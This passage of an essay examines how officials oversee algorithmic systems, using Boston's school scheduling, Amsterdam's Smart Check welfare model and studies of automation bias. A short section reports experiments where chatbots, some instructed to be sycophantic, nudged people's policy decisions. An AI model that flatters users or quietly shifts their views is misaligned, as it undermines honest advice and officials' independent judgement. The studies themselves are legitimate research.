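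Those who would give control to institutions and residents have a strong argument here, because someone has to decide which goals get a setting at all. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026), a study of adjustable language models, calls the choice of which trade-offs to expose "a governance question". The example also suggests that a council should vote on a limit on waiting times rather than a permitted range for w, because the limit is harder to misread. A range of 0.60 to 0.65 looks cautious but includes both extreme plans, while the much wider range of 0 to 0.60 includes only one. Councillors would still need to know before the vote that tightening the waiting limit from 70 seconds to 69 would add 12 seconds to the average driver's delay.

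## Whether officials have the information and time to choose

At the invented junction, a councillor could see from a three-row table how much worse the tighter limit is for drivers. A real city has more options than anyone can list, and some of the effects reach people the software does not count. Boston's school district and Amsterdam's welfare department each worked hard on the goals of an automated system, but learned something important only after choosing them.

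### Boston's buses and school start times

Until 2017, staff at Boston's school district planned bus routes by hand for 125 public schools and more than 80 private and charter schools. This typically took ten people two months of overtime, according to *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, an article from INFORMS, the professional body for operations research. Staff also had no reliable way to predict what a policy change would cost. In 2016, a change to one school's start time unexpectedly added more than $1 million to costs.

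In April 2017, the district published its routing rules and students' approximate addresses and invited outsiders to design better routes. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) explains how the team's software works. It assigns students to stops near their homes and joins the stops into bus trips. For each school it prepares several sets of trips, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides, because the best set for one school may fit badly with the other schools' trips. It then picks one set per school so that as many buses as possible can finish at one school and go on to the next.

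The software's routes needed 530 buses, while the routes planned by hand needed 650. To ease the transition, the district took only 50 buses off the road in the first year. That saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Route Fifty (2019) reported that two years later the district was still running the algorithm every summer and then changing routes by hand during the year.

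Start times were more difficult. A 1990 policy had assigned each school a start time of 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 and promised to rotate them every five years, but the district never enforced the rotation. By 2017, over 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, although medical research links early starts to poor sleep and health in teenagers. Officials said that starting them later without raising transport costs would require younger children to start earlier, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017).

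The MIT team's model gives every possible timetable a total cost. In simplified notation:

Total = Σₖ wₖ · [ Σ aₖ(S, t_S) + Σ bₖ(S, t_S, R, t_R) ]

Here k indexes the district's objectives, and wₖ is the weight on objective k. S and R are two schools, and t_S and t_R are their start times. The first term, a, measures how bad a start time is for one school on its own. The second, b, measures how badly two schools' start times fit together, for example because one bus could not serve both in turn. The software picks a few schools at random, finds the best start times for them while keeping the others fixed, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement.

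The district's consultations had produced four main objectives, which it wanted to achieve equitably: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special-needs students, and savings to reinvest in classrooms. The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and officials compared a small number of complete schedules. The comparison published by Bertsimas and colleagues lists each schedule's early high school starts, late elementary finishes, survey satisfaction score and spread of start times, but not how much each school's start time would change.

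The schedule that officials chose cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 per cent and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. The district expected to free up to $18 million for classrooms. The Boston School Committee approved the policy unanimously in December 2017. NBC Boston reported that 105 of the 125 schools would have new times.

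Some elementary schools were to start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. The law professor Ellen Goodman describes a petition with more than 8,000 signatures and a meeting where about 80 people testified against the plan (*Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, The Regulatory Review). On 22 December, roughly two weeks after the vote, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the schedule. His letter said the changes had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (printed in full in *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, Dorchester Reporter).

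Chang withdrew the new times but not the policy behind them, which lists measurable objectives for any future timetable. The committee approved that list before the protests, so it could not include what officials learned from the protests.

### What officials knew and what parents told them

The district had consulted widely. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), its slides for the School Committee, gives a total of about 20,000 people engaged. About half of that total was website views, but 6,365 parents and 2,102 school staff had answered a survey. Officials knew from the survey that starts between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular and that no time would please everyone. Parents had asked them for more childcare before and after school, and one had told them that a late finish made it possible to work until five.

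The officials also knew how large the changes were. Goodman quotes their statement that some schools would have to shift by "two hours or more". In an earlier essay for The Regulatory Review, she notes that the district recognised in its equity statement that change might be especially hard for lower-income families.

Officials knew much less about what the schedule would do to a particular household. In the survey behind their chart of preferences, people rated each start time from 1 to 7. A parent could rate 7:15 as bad, but the rating didn't show whether the reason was the hour itself, that the child was then starting at 9:30, or that an older brother's school started at a different time. Those details emerged once families could look up their own schools. Some would have had to manage three bus schedules over 90 minutes, and some teenagers would have finished too late for their jobs.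 The parents' group QUEST circulated an estimate that after-school care for two children at one YMCA cost more than $700 a month, about a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

Bertsimas and colleagues also found lower survey response rates at schools with more disadvantaged students. This may help explain why a plan designed partly for equity met opposition from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). By the district's count, about 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Previously, the highest share had been 39 per cent, among white students. The NAACP and a civil rights lawyers' group objected that poorer households had less flexibility to adjust. A plan can distribute good start times equally and still put most of the hardship of changing on the households least able to adjust.

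Bertsimas and colleagues wrote that the protesters' concerns could become objectives in the same formula. In the notation above, the length of a school's move would go into a, and b would account for families with children at two schools, but none of the four main objectives included anything like this. A simple penalty for the length of a move would add 54,000 pupil-minutes if a school of 400 pupils moved from 9:30 to 7:15, and the software would weigh that against buses and sleep.

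Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought people would have accepted the schedule if they had understood what the algorithm was optimising for. Goodman agrees that better explanations and a tool for trying out alternatives might have helped, but she concedes that too many families may have found the change unacceptable. The NAACP's objection supports her doubt because it concerned a burden that the stated objectives left out, so explaining them more clearly would not have addressed it.

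### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did measure the effect it cared about most, but still could not predict it. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home. More than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

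Amsterdam gave code, documents and results to three newsrooms, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint story appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the technical analysis is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

The model calculated a risk score for each application from 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and past benefits, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

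The city then had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common measures for the original model, in which a person counts as wrongly flagged if the application did not need investigating:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
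| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants do worse on the last. If the groups differ in how many applications need investigating, improving one measure can worsen another. The city explicitly chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, and officials could explain that they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

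In 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also examined its own caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

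To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data, changing how much each past case counted in training. These weights are different from the ones that set how much one goal counts against another. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of 100 past cases with a non-Western nationality deserved investigation, against 40 of 100 with a Western nationality. In the non-Western group, the team could count each of the 60 cases that deserved investigation as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 that didn't as 1.25, so that both sets count as about 50. Doing the reverse in the Western group would balance it too. The model is then less likely to treat facts that go along with nationality as signs of error.

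After Amsterdam's weights moved in these directions, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of people in the two groups. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in the public Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that Smart Check treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

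The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it asked the city to end the experiment. Members of the elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot.

### What the live pilot found

In spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others.

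The two published accounts of the pilot conflict. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse is right, the city knew how often the model's flags were wrong but could no longer tell whether caseworkers would have done better with the same applicants.

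Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

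Groot Wassink had real authority to stop the system, and he used it, but he could not get the result that the city had specified. Stopping also had a drawback that few people discussed. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city went back to a process its own analysis had found to be biased. In Boston, likewise, most high school students continued to start school before 8:00. Officials who lack the information to change a goal usually keep the old arrangement, even if nobody has examined it as closely as the new one.

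### Facts that did not reach the people choosing

An official who changes a goal needs to know who will gain and who will lose, but a city may not check this even when it has the data. Amsterdam's correction for nationality made its model less fair to parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged. A spokesperson said the city's bias analysis "did not look at" whether applicants had children, but the city was able to produce figures for parents when Lighthouse Reports requested them.

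Other effects do not appear in the data. A detector at a crossing can count a pedestrian who waits, but not somebody who gave up walking because of the wait. The bus records in Boston contained addresses and travel times, but not parents' work shifts. Officials can learn such things from surveys and complaints, although these miss people too. The MIT team noticed that most critics at the Boston meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. Officials who follow the loudest complaints may therefore address needs missing from the data but overlook those of people in poorer areas.

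Officials can see some of a system's effects only after people have lived with it. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". Even then, officials may have too little evidence to tell. Suppose a pilot wrongly flags 100 people from two groups of equal size, 55 women and 45 men. Women are then 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, the same gap as in Amsterdam. But 100 tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. If the pilot wrongly flagged 1,000 people with the same gap, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. An official who wants to be sure therefore has to let more people go through needless investigations first.

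Officials may also be unable to trace a result to one decision. Between the 2022 test and the pilot, Amsterdam had reweighted the model, the applicants were different people, and being flagged now had consequences. Lighthouse Reports had difficulty explaining why performance declined. It thought the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix, but the reversal of the bias was harder to explain. When the city reran parts of the analysis, it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. A city can reduce this problem by running the old and new settings on the same cases and acting on the results of only one setting. Two settings cannot control the same traffic light at the same time, so engineers could change the weights at half of a group of similar junctions and compare the two halves.

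Some facts are known only to the supplier. Amsterdam had built its model in-house and chosen a type of algorithm that people can read, yet the journalists' own tests still took eight months. A council that buys a closed product has less information to examine. It can require access to test data and simulations in the contract, but it still needs someone who knows what to ask.

Slowness can be an obstacle as well as secrecy, even when the supplier cooperates. In Boston, the researchers needed 30 minutes to produce each schedule, and officials depended on them for every alternative. When San Francisco asked some of the same researchers for help in December 2020, they cut the time to tens of seconds by accepting a rougher estimate of bus costs. Officials could tick their constraints in a spreadsheet and look at the best schedules themselves, according to UVA Darden, the business school where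 Delarue now works. Delarue concluded that optimisation mattered, but less than letting people who knew the district explore what was possible.

San Francisco set new start times for its 133 schools by April 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year. A year later, a majority of the elementary school parents and staff surveyed approved of the new times. The faster tool was not the only reason for these results. California had passed a law requiring later starts, and the schools had been teaching online, so families had fewer existing routines to lose. Still, officials who can try 50 alternatives in an afternoon are more likely to discover an unwelcome effect than officials who must ask for each one.

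### How much time a review takes

The systems in these cities act at very different speeds. Boston's routing algorithm produces a master plan once a year, so officials can study each plan before buses run on it. Smart Check scored applications as they came in. A junction with a 90-second cycle completes about 350,000 cycles a year, and if the city reviews its weights annually, each review covers all of those cycles.

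Reviewing every junction in a large city once a year would take much of an engineer's time, even if each review were short. London has about 6,400 signal sites, so ten minutes on each would take about 1,070 hours. That is about two-thirds of the 1,600 working hours that the table assumes an engineer has in a year.

| Review of each site | Hours a year | Full-time engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, once a year | 1,070 | 0.7 |
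| 10 minutes, every quarter | 4,270 | 2.7 |
| 1 hour, once a year | 6,400 | 4 |

A large transport authority could afford any of these, but it is less clear what an engineer could do in ten minutes. The engineer could compare this year's waits with last year's and read a few complaints, if the figures are already on the screen, but would not have time to visit the junction or find out why older people have stopped crossing there.

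An elected politician who gave the subject an hour a month would have under seven seconds a year for each site. She could use those 12 hours better by setting a policy for each of a few kinds of site, such as crossings near schools or junctions on roads with frequent buses. She would also need a list of the sites where results had departed most from the policy for their kind. The engineers who sort the sites and compile the list would then have a good deal of influence over what she sees.

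Adjusting goals more often would not necessarily give officials more control. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) varied how often software prompted people supervising a simulated network of unmanned vehicles to consider a new plan. Rapid replanning could increase the supervisors' workload so much that the system performed worse. Supervisors who ignored the prompts and kept imposing new plans added to their own workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Directing vehicles from moment to moment is much more hurried than revising a city's traffic policy, so the result is of little use for judging annual or quarterly reviews. It is more relevant to a control room where staff can alter weights throughout the day. Busy supervisors may also start to accept whatever the system recommends.

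### When goals can wait and when they cannot

Defenders of goal-setting can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that officials who set goals don't have to keep pace with the system. They can take months, consult the public and run simulations before anything changes. Boston supports them in one respect. The district published its schedule about nine months before it was due to take effect, which gave parents time to find the faults and Chang time to withdraw it. The process was bruising, but it got the missing information to officials in time. If the district had published a draft in the summer showing each family's new times, officials might have had that information before the committee voted.

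Advance review works less well when conditions change between reviews. More than half of the cases in Smart Check's training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. Deliberating about fairness could not have corrected that mismatch, and the city needed live results to see its effects. A new housing estate can similarly make a carefully chosen traffic setting out of date.

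Waiting to review a system also does more damage when its errors can cause lasting harm. Suppose a fault makes a benefits model wrongly flag five people a week. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any time, it will run for an average of six months before an annual review and affect 130 people. With monthly reviews, the average would be about 11 people. But a month produces only about 20 wrongful flags, far too few to show whether the model is treating one group worse than another. A city could review the total every month, compare groups once there are enough cases, and let people appeal in the meantime. With a traffic signal, it can usually wait for better data.

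Officials have the least time to choose during emergencies. If a flood closes a bridge at five in the afternoon, weights that suited the ordinary rush hour may send buses and ambulances into the same queue. The city can prepare by choosing emergency weights in advance, testing them in a simulation and letting the duty engineer switch to them. She then has to recognise which emergency she is facing, which is a much smaller task than setting priorities from scratch. But if the flood closes two bridges and the plan covers only one, she has a few minutes to guess what elected politicians would want.

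## Whether officials defer to the system's advice

An engineer with only a few minutes to choose may accept whatever settings the software recommends. A council with months to decide may do the same if its members trust the supplier's proposal more than their own judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such recommendations without enough checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two errors it can cause. People make a *commission error* when they act on wrong advice despite contradictory information, and an *omission error* when they miss a problem, or fail to act on it, because the system did not flag it.

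If benefits software flags an honest claimant and an officer stops her payments without reading the bank statement that would have cleared her, the officer has made a commission error, and the claimant will probably complain. An omission error occurs when the software fails to flag someone whose payments are too low and the officer therefore never opens the file. This error may never be discovered.

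Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Participants did a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events it failed to announce, and followed wrong recommendations even when the instruments showed they were wrong. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

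In a cockpit, the instruments can show that the advice is wrong. Much government work involves predicting what people will do, where researchers have often found the opposite of automation bias, *algorithm aversion*. People who have seen a system make mistakes stop using its advice, even when it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, where someone could in principle establish the truth at the time, while most studies of algorithm aversion concern predictions. Caseworkers therefore may not respond to advice the way pilots do.

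### Advice that fits what people already think

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) distinguished general deference to machines from *selective adherence*, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. In the first of their three experiments, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm's prediction more than the expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias.

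The second experiment gave the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

The third experiment tested Dutch civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed without a similar test of civil servants from before the scandal.

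Another Dutch experiment, *‘Just like I thought’*, gave police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers who behave this way will reject some bad advice, but they will also reject good advice that contradicts their prejudices, so a fair system would do little to correct them.

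Court records show similar patterns outside the laboratory. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They also describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had produced some incorrect recommendations. Judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offences, but discounted mistakenly harsh ones. Judges in both states were using the discretion that many oversight policies ask for, which made racial disparities worse in Kentucky but protected some defendants from excessive sentences in Maryland.

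### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

Advice can change outcomes even when people seem to ignore most of it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues showed this in an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants did a timed addition task and, in a separate game, decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender.

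The researchers used the results to train software that predicted who would do well. A "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs. About a third received advice from the fair version, a third from the generic version, and a third received none. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

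The researchers warned participants who used the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed its advice as often as others followed the fair version's. Gaudeul and colleagues reported a rate of 55 per cent for both versions in a conference abstract. This is low, since someone choosing between two applicants at random would agree with the advice half the time. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

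The advice still affected which applicants succeeded. Professionals who received no advice favoured women. The fair version removed that preference, while the generic version, which strongly favoured men, reversed it. The generic version also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair version did not reduce bias by nationality.

The Commission's own summaries emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both statements are accurate, but someone who read only the first might conclude that unfair advice does little harm, or from only the second that professionals approved whatever the system recommended.

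Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that they had observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, with people overriding the fair version to suit their own preferences. In their data, however, these preferences influenced choices about as much with either version as with no advice. The software seems to have shifted everybody's choices a little without changing how much their own prejudices counted. The participants were not public officials, and they were choosing people to do sums or repay a few euros, so the size of the shift may not carry over to a benefits office. The experiment does show that a city can't rule out harm from unfair advice just because its staff often disagree with it.

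### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania provides a rare record of what trained staff did when a real system gave them wrong scores. Call workers at its child-welfare hotline decide whether to *screen in* a report of possible abuse or neglect, or send it for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarises hundreds of pieces of administrative data in a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool labels a case a "mandatory screen-in" if the part of the score that predicts a child's removal from home is 18 or higher, but a worker can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

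The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated scores from incorrect information. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, some made before the county began using the tool.

Workers had clearly responded to the tool by changing which reports they screened in. The overall share stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the county investigates as many reports as it has the resources for. But among reports whose correct score was high enough for the mandatory label, the share screened in rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

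But workers did not always follow the system's advice. They screened in 66 per cent of the cases that displayed the mandatory label, and 57 per cent of those that displayed it by mistake. They dealt better with scores that were too low. Among cases showing a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of the first group and 15 per cent of the second.

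For families who should have had the mandatory label, the displayed score made almost no difference. Workers were just as likely to screen them in when the tool showed a removal score more than 12 points too low, so they avoided most of the omission errors the fault could have caused. They were less successful at avoiding commission errors, since they still investigated most of the families labelled by mistake. Some of those families probably had correct scores just under 18, so investigating them may have been reasonable anyway.

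The workers need not have realised that any score was wrong. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's history in the county's records, which still held the correct information. Someone who read that a child had been the subject of several earlier reports would have been worried whatever the tool displayed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it was important that the workers had this access and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They could not test either explanation, because the county had not varied the conditions. They also did not know whether people who joined the hotline later would do as well.

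### What an acceptance rate can show

If the Allegheny staff had accepted 99 per cent of the tool's recommendations, many people would have taken it as proof of automation bias. But a high rate is also what a very accurate system and careful staff would produce. Suppose two benefits offices each receive 1,000 recommendations:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 980 | 900 |
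| Correct ones that staff accept | 975 | 720 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong ones that staff accept | 5 | 80 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 98% | 80% |

Staff in office A accept almost everything but catch 15 of the 20 mistakes. Staff in office B accept 80 per cent of the correct recommendations and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, so their rejections are no better than random. Because office B rejects more recommendations overall, an auditor who saw only the last row of the table would probably think its staff more independent and worry about office A instead.

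The important measure is the gap between how often staff accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. That gap is 74 percentage points in office A and zero in office B. Calculating it requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues could find out because the fault had an identifiable cause, but most offices would need to create the evidence, for example by having a second officer decide a random sample of cases without seeing the advice. The sample should include cases that the system did not flag, because otherwise the office would find commission errors but no omission errors.

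Even a large gap does not show how much staff trust a system. The Allegheny score measures a child's risk, but call workers must also consider recent investigations and available resources. A worker who believes the score completely might still decide against an investigation because a colleague visited the same family last week. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore distinguish trust from adherence whenever the system's objective leaves out something relevant to the decision. Similarly, a benefits officer who never overrides a system may disagree with it but lack the time to write the justification her manager requires.

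### Workload, practice and accountability

Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on a system too much. *Computer Says No* (2021), on algorithmic advice in organisations, cites evidence that reducing the mental load on staff weakens automation bias. Spatola adds that productivity targets and standard procedures can turn checking into routine acceptance, because questioning the system is harder for the employee than going along with it. A city that buys software to save staff time, and then raises each officer's caseload to match, may leave officers too little time to check the system's advice carefully.

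Practice with the system doesn't reliably reduce deference. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after being told how the algorithm worked. Walter's (2023) policy brief cites another online experiment in which participants could neither identify wrong recommendations nor improve them. Walter concludes that organisations should use human monitors only where they have been shown to prevent harm.

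The Allegheny workers had a different kind of practice, having made the decision without the tool. In principle, they also received some feedback, because an investigation shows whether a family needs help. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study complained that they never found out whether their choices or the software's had been right, and in follow-up interviews they asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. That seems reasonable, since a new employee told to "use your judgement" learns very little about which facts the software has already counted.

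According to *Computer Says No*, people who feel accountable for a decision generally examine it more thoroughly and consider more information. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this finding is especially relevant to experts in the public eye and to elected officials, such as judges.

It also matters whom officials are accountable to. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer. When its interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. A benefits officer who answers to a manager for the number of cases closed each day may be highly accountable and still have good reason to accept wrong advice quickly.

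### Advice from language models

Officials can now also discuss a decision with a chatbot, which answers objections and may adapt its advice to the person asking. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to food assistance in the United States, cites a randomised trial which found that chatbots can help caseworkers with factual questions when the chatbots' answers are accurate. Because such questions have correct answers, a supervisor can check the chatbot's advice against the rules, which isn't possible when the question is whether a city should give more weight to pedestrians.

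Two experiments from 2026 tested choices closer to that kind, though neither tested officials in their jobs. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour*, asked people to decide on a real donation. Some first discussed it with a chatbot, some with another person, and some decided without a discussion. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

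*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 30 tasks, including questions about redistributing income and supporting public policies. Each participant completed ten. For each task, they first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI model or went straight to the decision. Some chats used a model instructed to be more sycophantic. The conversations brought decisions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although even the ordinary model tended to sympathise with people's first inclinations, which could have made opinions more extreme. If councillors' preferred limits on pedestrian waiting times had a standard deviation of ten seconds, 0.22 standard deviations would be about two seconds.

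These results may be compatible. If a conversation led generous people to give a little less and others to give a little more, the average donation would stay the same. The tasks also differed, and a model may have more influence on a question about economic policy than on whether to give money away. In either case, an official's opinion of a chatbot is poor evidence of its influence. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study admired advice that did not change what they gave, and a councillor might dismiss a chatbot's advice and still end up with a more conventional view than she started with.

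A shift of this size would be hard to see in one council. But if many cities consulted the same model about their priorities, their policies might become more alike without anyone deciding that they should. Some councillors might welcome advice that moderated their more extreme colleagues, but residents who had voted for an unusual policy would have more reason to object.

### When the system proposes the goals

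The studies of caseworkers, judges and recruiters concern advice on one person at a time. A system can also influence officials earlier, by recommending the weights or defining what the weights measure. Ji argues that an AI system's authority often begins before the final decision, when "need becomes a predicted cost" and "merit becomes a score". An official who accepts those definitions may still exercise real discretion over each case, but only within terms that somebody else has set.

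Officials can make both errors when they set goals. A council would make a commission error if it accepted a recommended pedestrian weight even though its own counts showed people waiting too long. It would make an omission error if it debated the weights for buses, cars and pedestrians without noticing that the formula had no term for people who need longer to cross. Omission errors seem more likely with goals than with single cases, because a caseworker can open a file that the system has not flagged, while officials have no similar record of a missing goal to check.

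Choosing a weight requires a value judgment and a forecast, and measuring the waits afterwards can reveal errors only in the forecast. The experiments on wrong advice therefore apply fairly directly to the forecast but only loosely to the value judgment.

Selective adherence can be appropriate when officials set a system's goals, but it is a problem when they assess its forecasts. A councillor who rejects a recommended weight because it conflicts with her priorities is overseeing the system's goals as she should. But suppose she has campaigned for a bus lane, and the software predicts that it will barely delay drivers. The police officers in the Dutch experiment followed advice that matched their intuition, and she may likewise accept this forecast without asking how the software produced it. An opponent of the bus lane might look for errors in the same forecast, so a council with members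 on both sides has some protection that a single official lacks.

The conditions that seem to have helped call workers in Allegheny are less common when officials set a system's goals. Call workers could compare the score with a family's records, but the only forecast of a new weight's effects may come from the supplier's simulation. Call workers also made thousands of decisions and had done the job without the tool, while a council might review its traffic weights once a year, and few of its members will have timed a junction's signals by hand. Complaints and site visits would give them some independent information, though mostly about the current weights rather than the proposed ones.

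Other conditions should make officials who set goals less likely to defer. They usually face less time pressure than a caseworker, and they rarely have to approve hundreds of recommendations in a row. Councillors also have to defend their choices in public, which should encourage them to check the system's advice, but only if voters connect a long wait at a crossing with a council vote on the system's weights several months earlier.

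The advice may also come from a person, such as a supplier's consultant. In Spatola's experiments, human expertise influenced decisions more than algorithmic expertise did, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no extra deference to algorithms. A council could therefore be at least as likely to accept a number that a consultant presents and defends at a meeting as the same number on a screen. To prevent undue deference, a city would have to examine the consultant's advice as carefully as the software's.

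A city could measure deference to proposed goals directly. Suppose it asks two similar groups of officials to choose a pedestrian weight for the same junction, and assigns them at random to see different recommendations:

Deference = (difference between the groups' average choices) ÷ (difference between the recommendations)

If one group sees a recommendation of 2 and chooses 2.3 on average, while the other sees 4 and chooses 3.7, deference is the difference between their choices divided by the difference between the recommendations, which is 1.4 ÷ 2, or 0.7. A result of 0 would mean the recommendation had no influence, and 1 would mean the officials' choices moved fully in line with it. As with acceptance rates, a high figure would not prove bias, since officials might reasonably assume that a recommendation drew on experience in other cities. The city could repeat the exercise with forecasts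 that clearly contradicted one of the recommendations. If the figure stayed at 0.7, the officials would be ignoring that evidence.

Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment came close to a test of this kind. Participants rated the importance of each characteristic, then saw how much importance the software gave each one, in the same format. But the researchers did not ask them to reconsider their own ratings. Letting half of the participants see the software's ratings first would have shown whether its priorities influenced theirs.

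Letting officials adjust a weight might make them less critical of a system. Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that people are less averse to an imperfect algorithm when they have some control over it, and will even give up accuracy to get that control. This is useful if the algorithm is good and people would otherwise refuse to use it. But an official may change a weight without changing the lights at all, as at the invented junction. She might then defend the system more confidently because she believes its decisions reflect her choice.

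## How the design of the screen shapes the choice

People who adjust a system's goals can feel more in control without getting clearly better results, as in an experiment at MIT. For *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues gave three groups different screens for similar planning software and compared how the groups worked.

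### Adjustable goals in a simulated mission

The 30 participants were students and researchers with an average age of 21. Each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles, one of them armed. The software divided the work among the vehicles, which searched for ten hidden targets, followed the ones they found and destroyed hostile ones when the rules allowed it.

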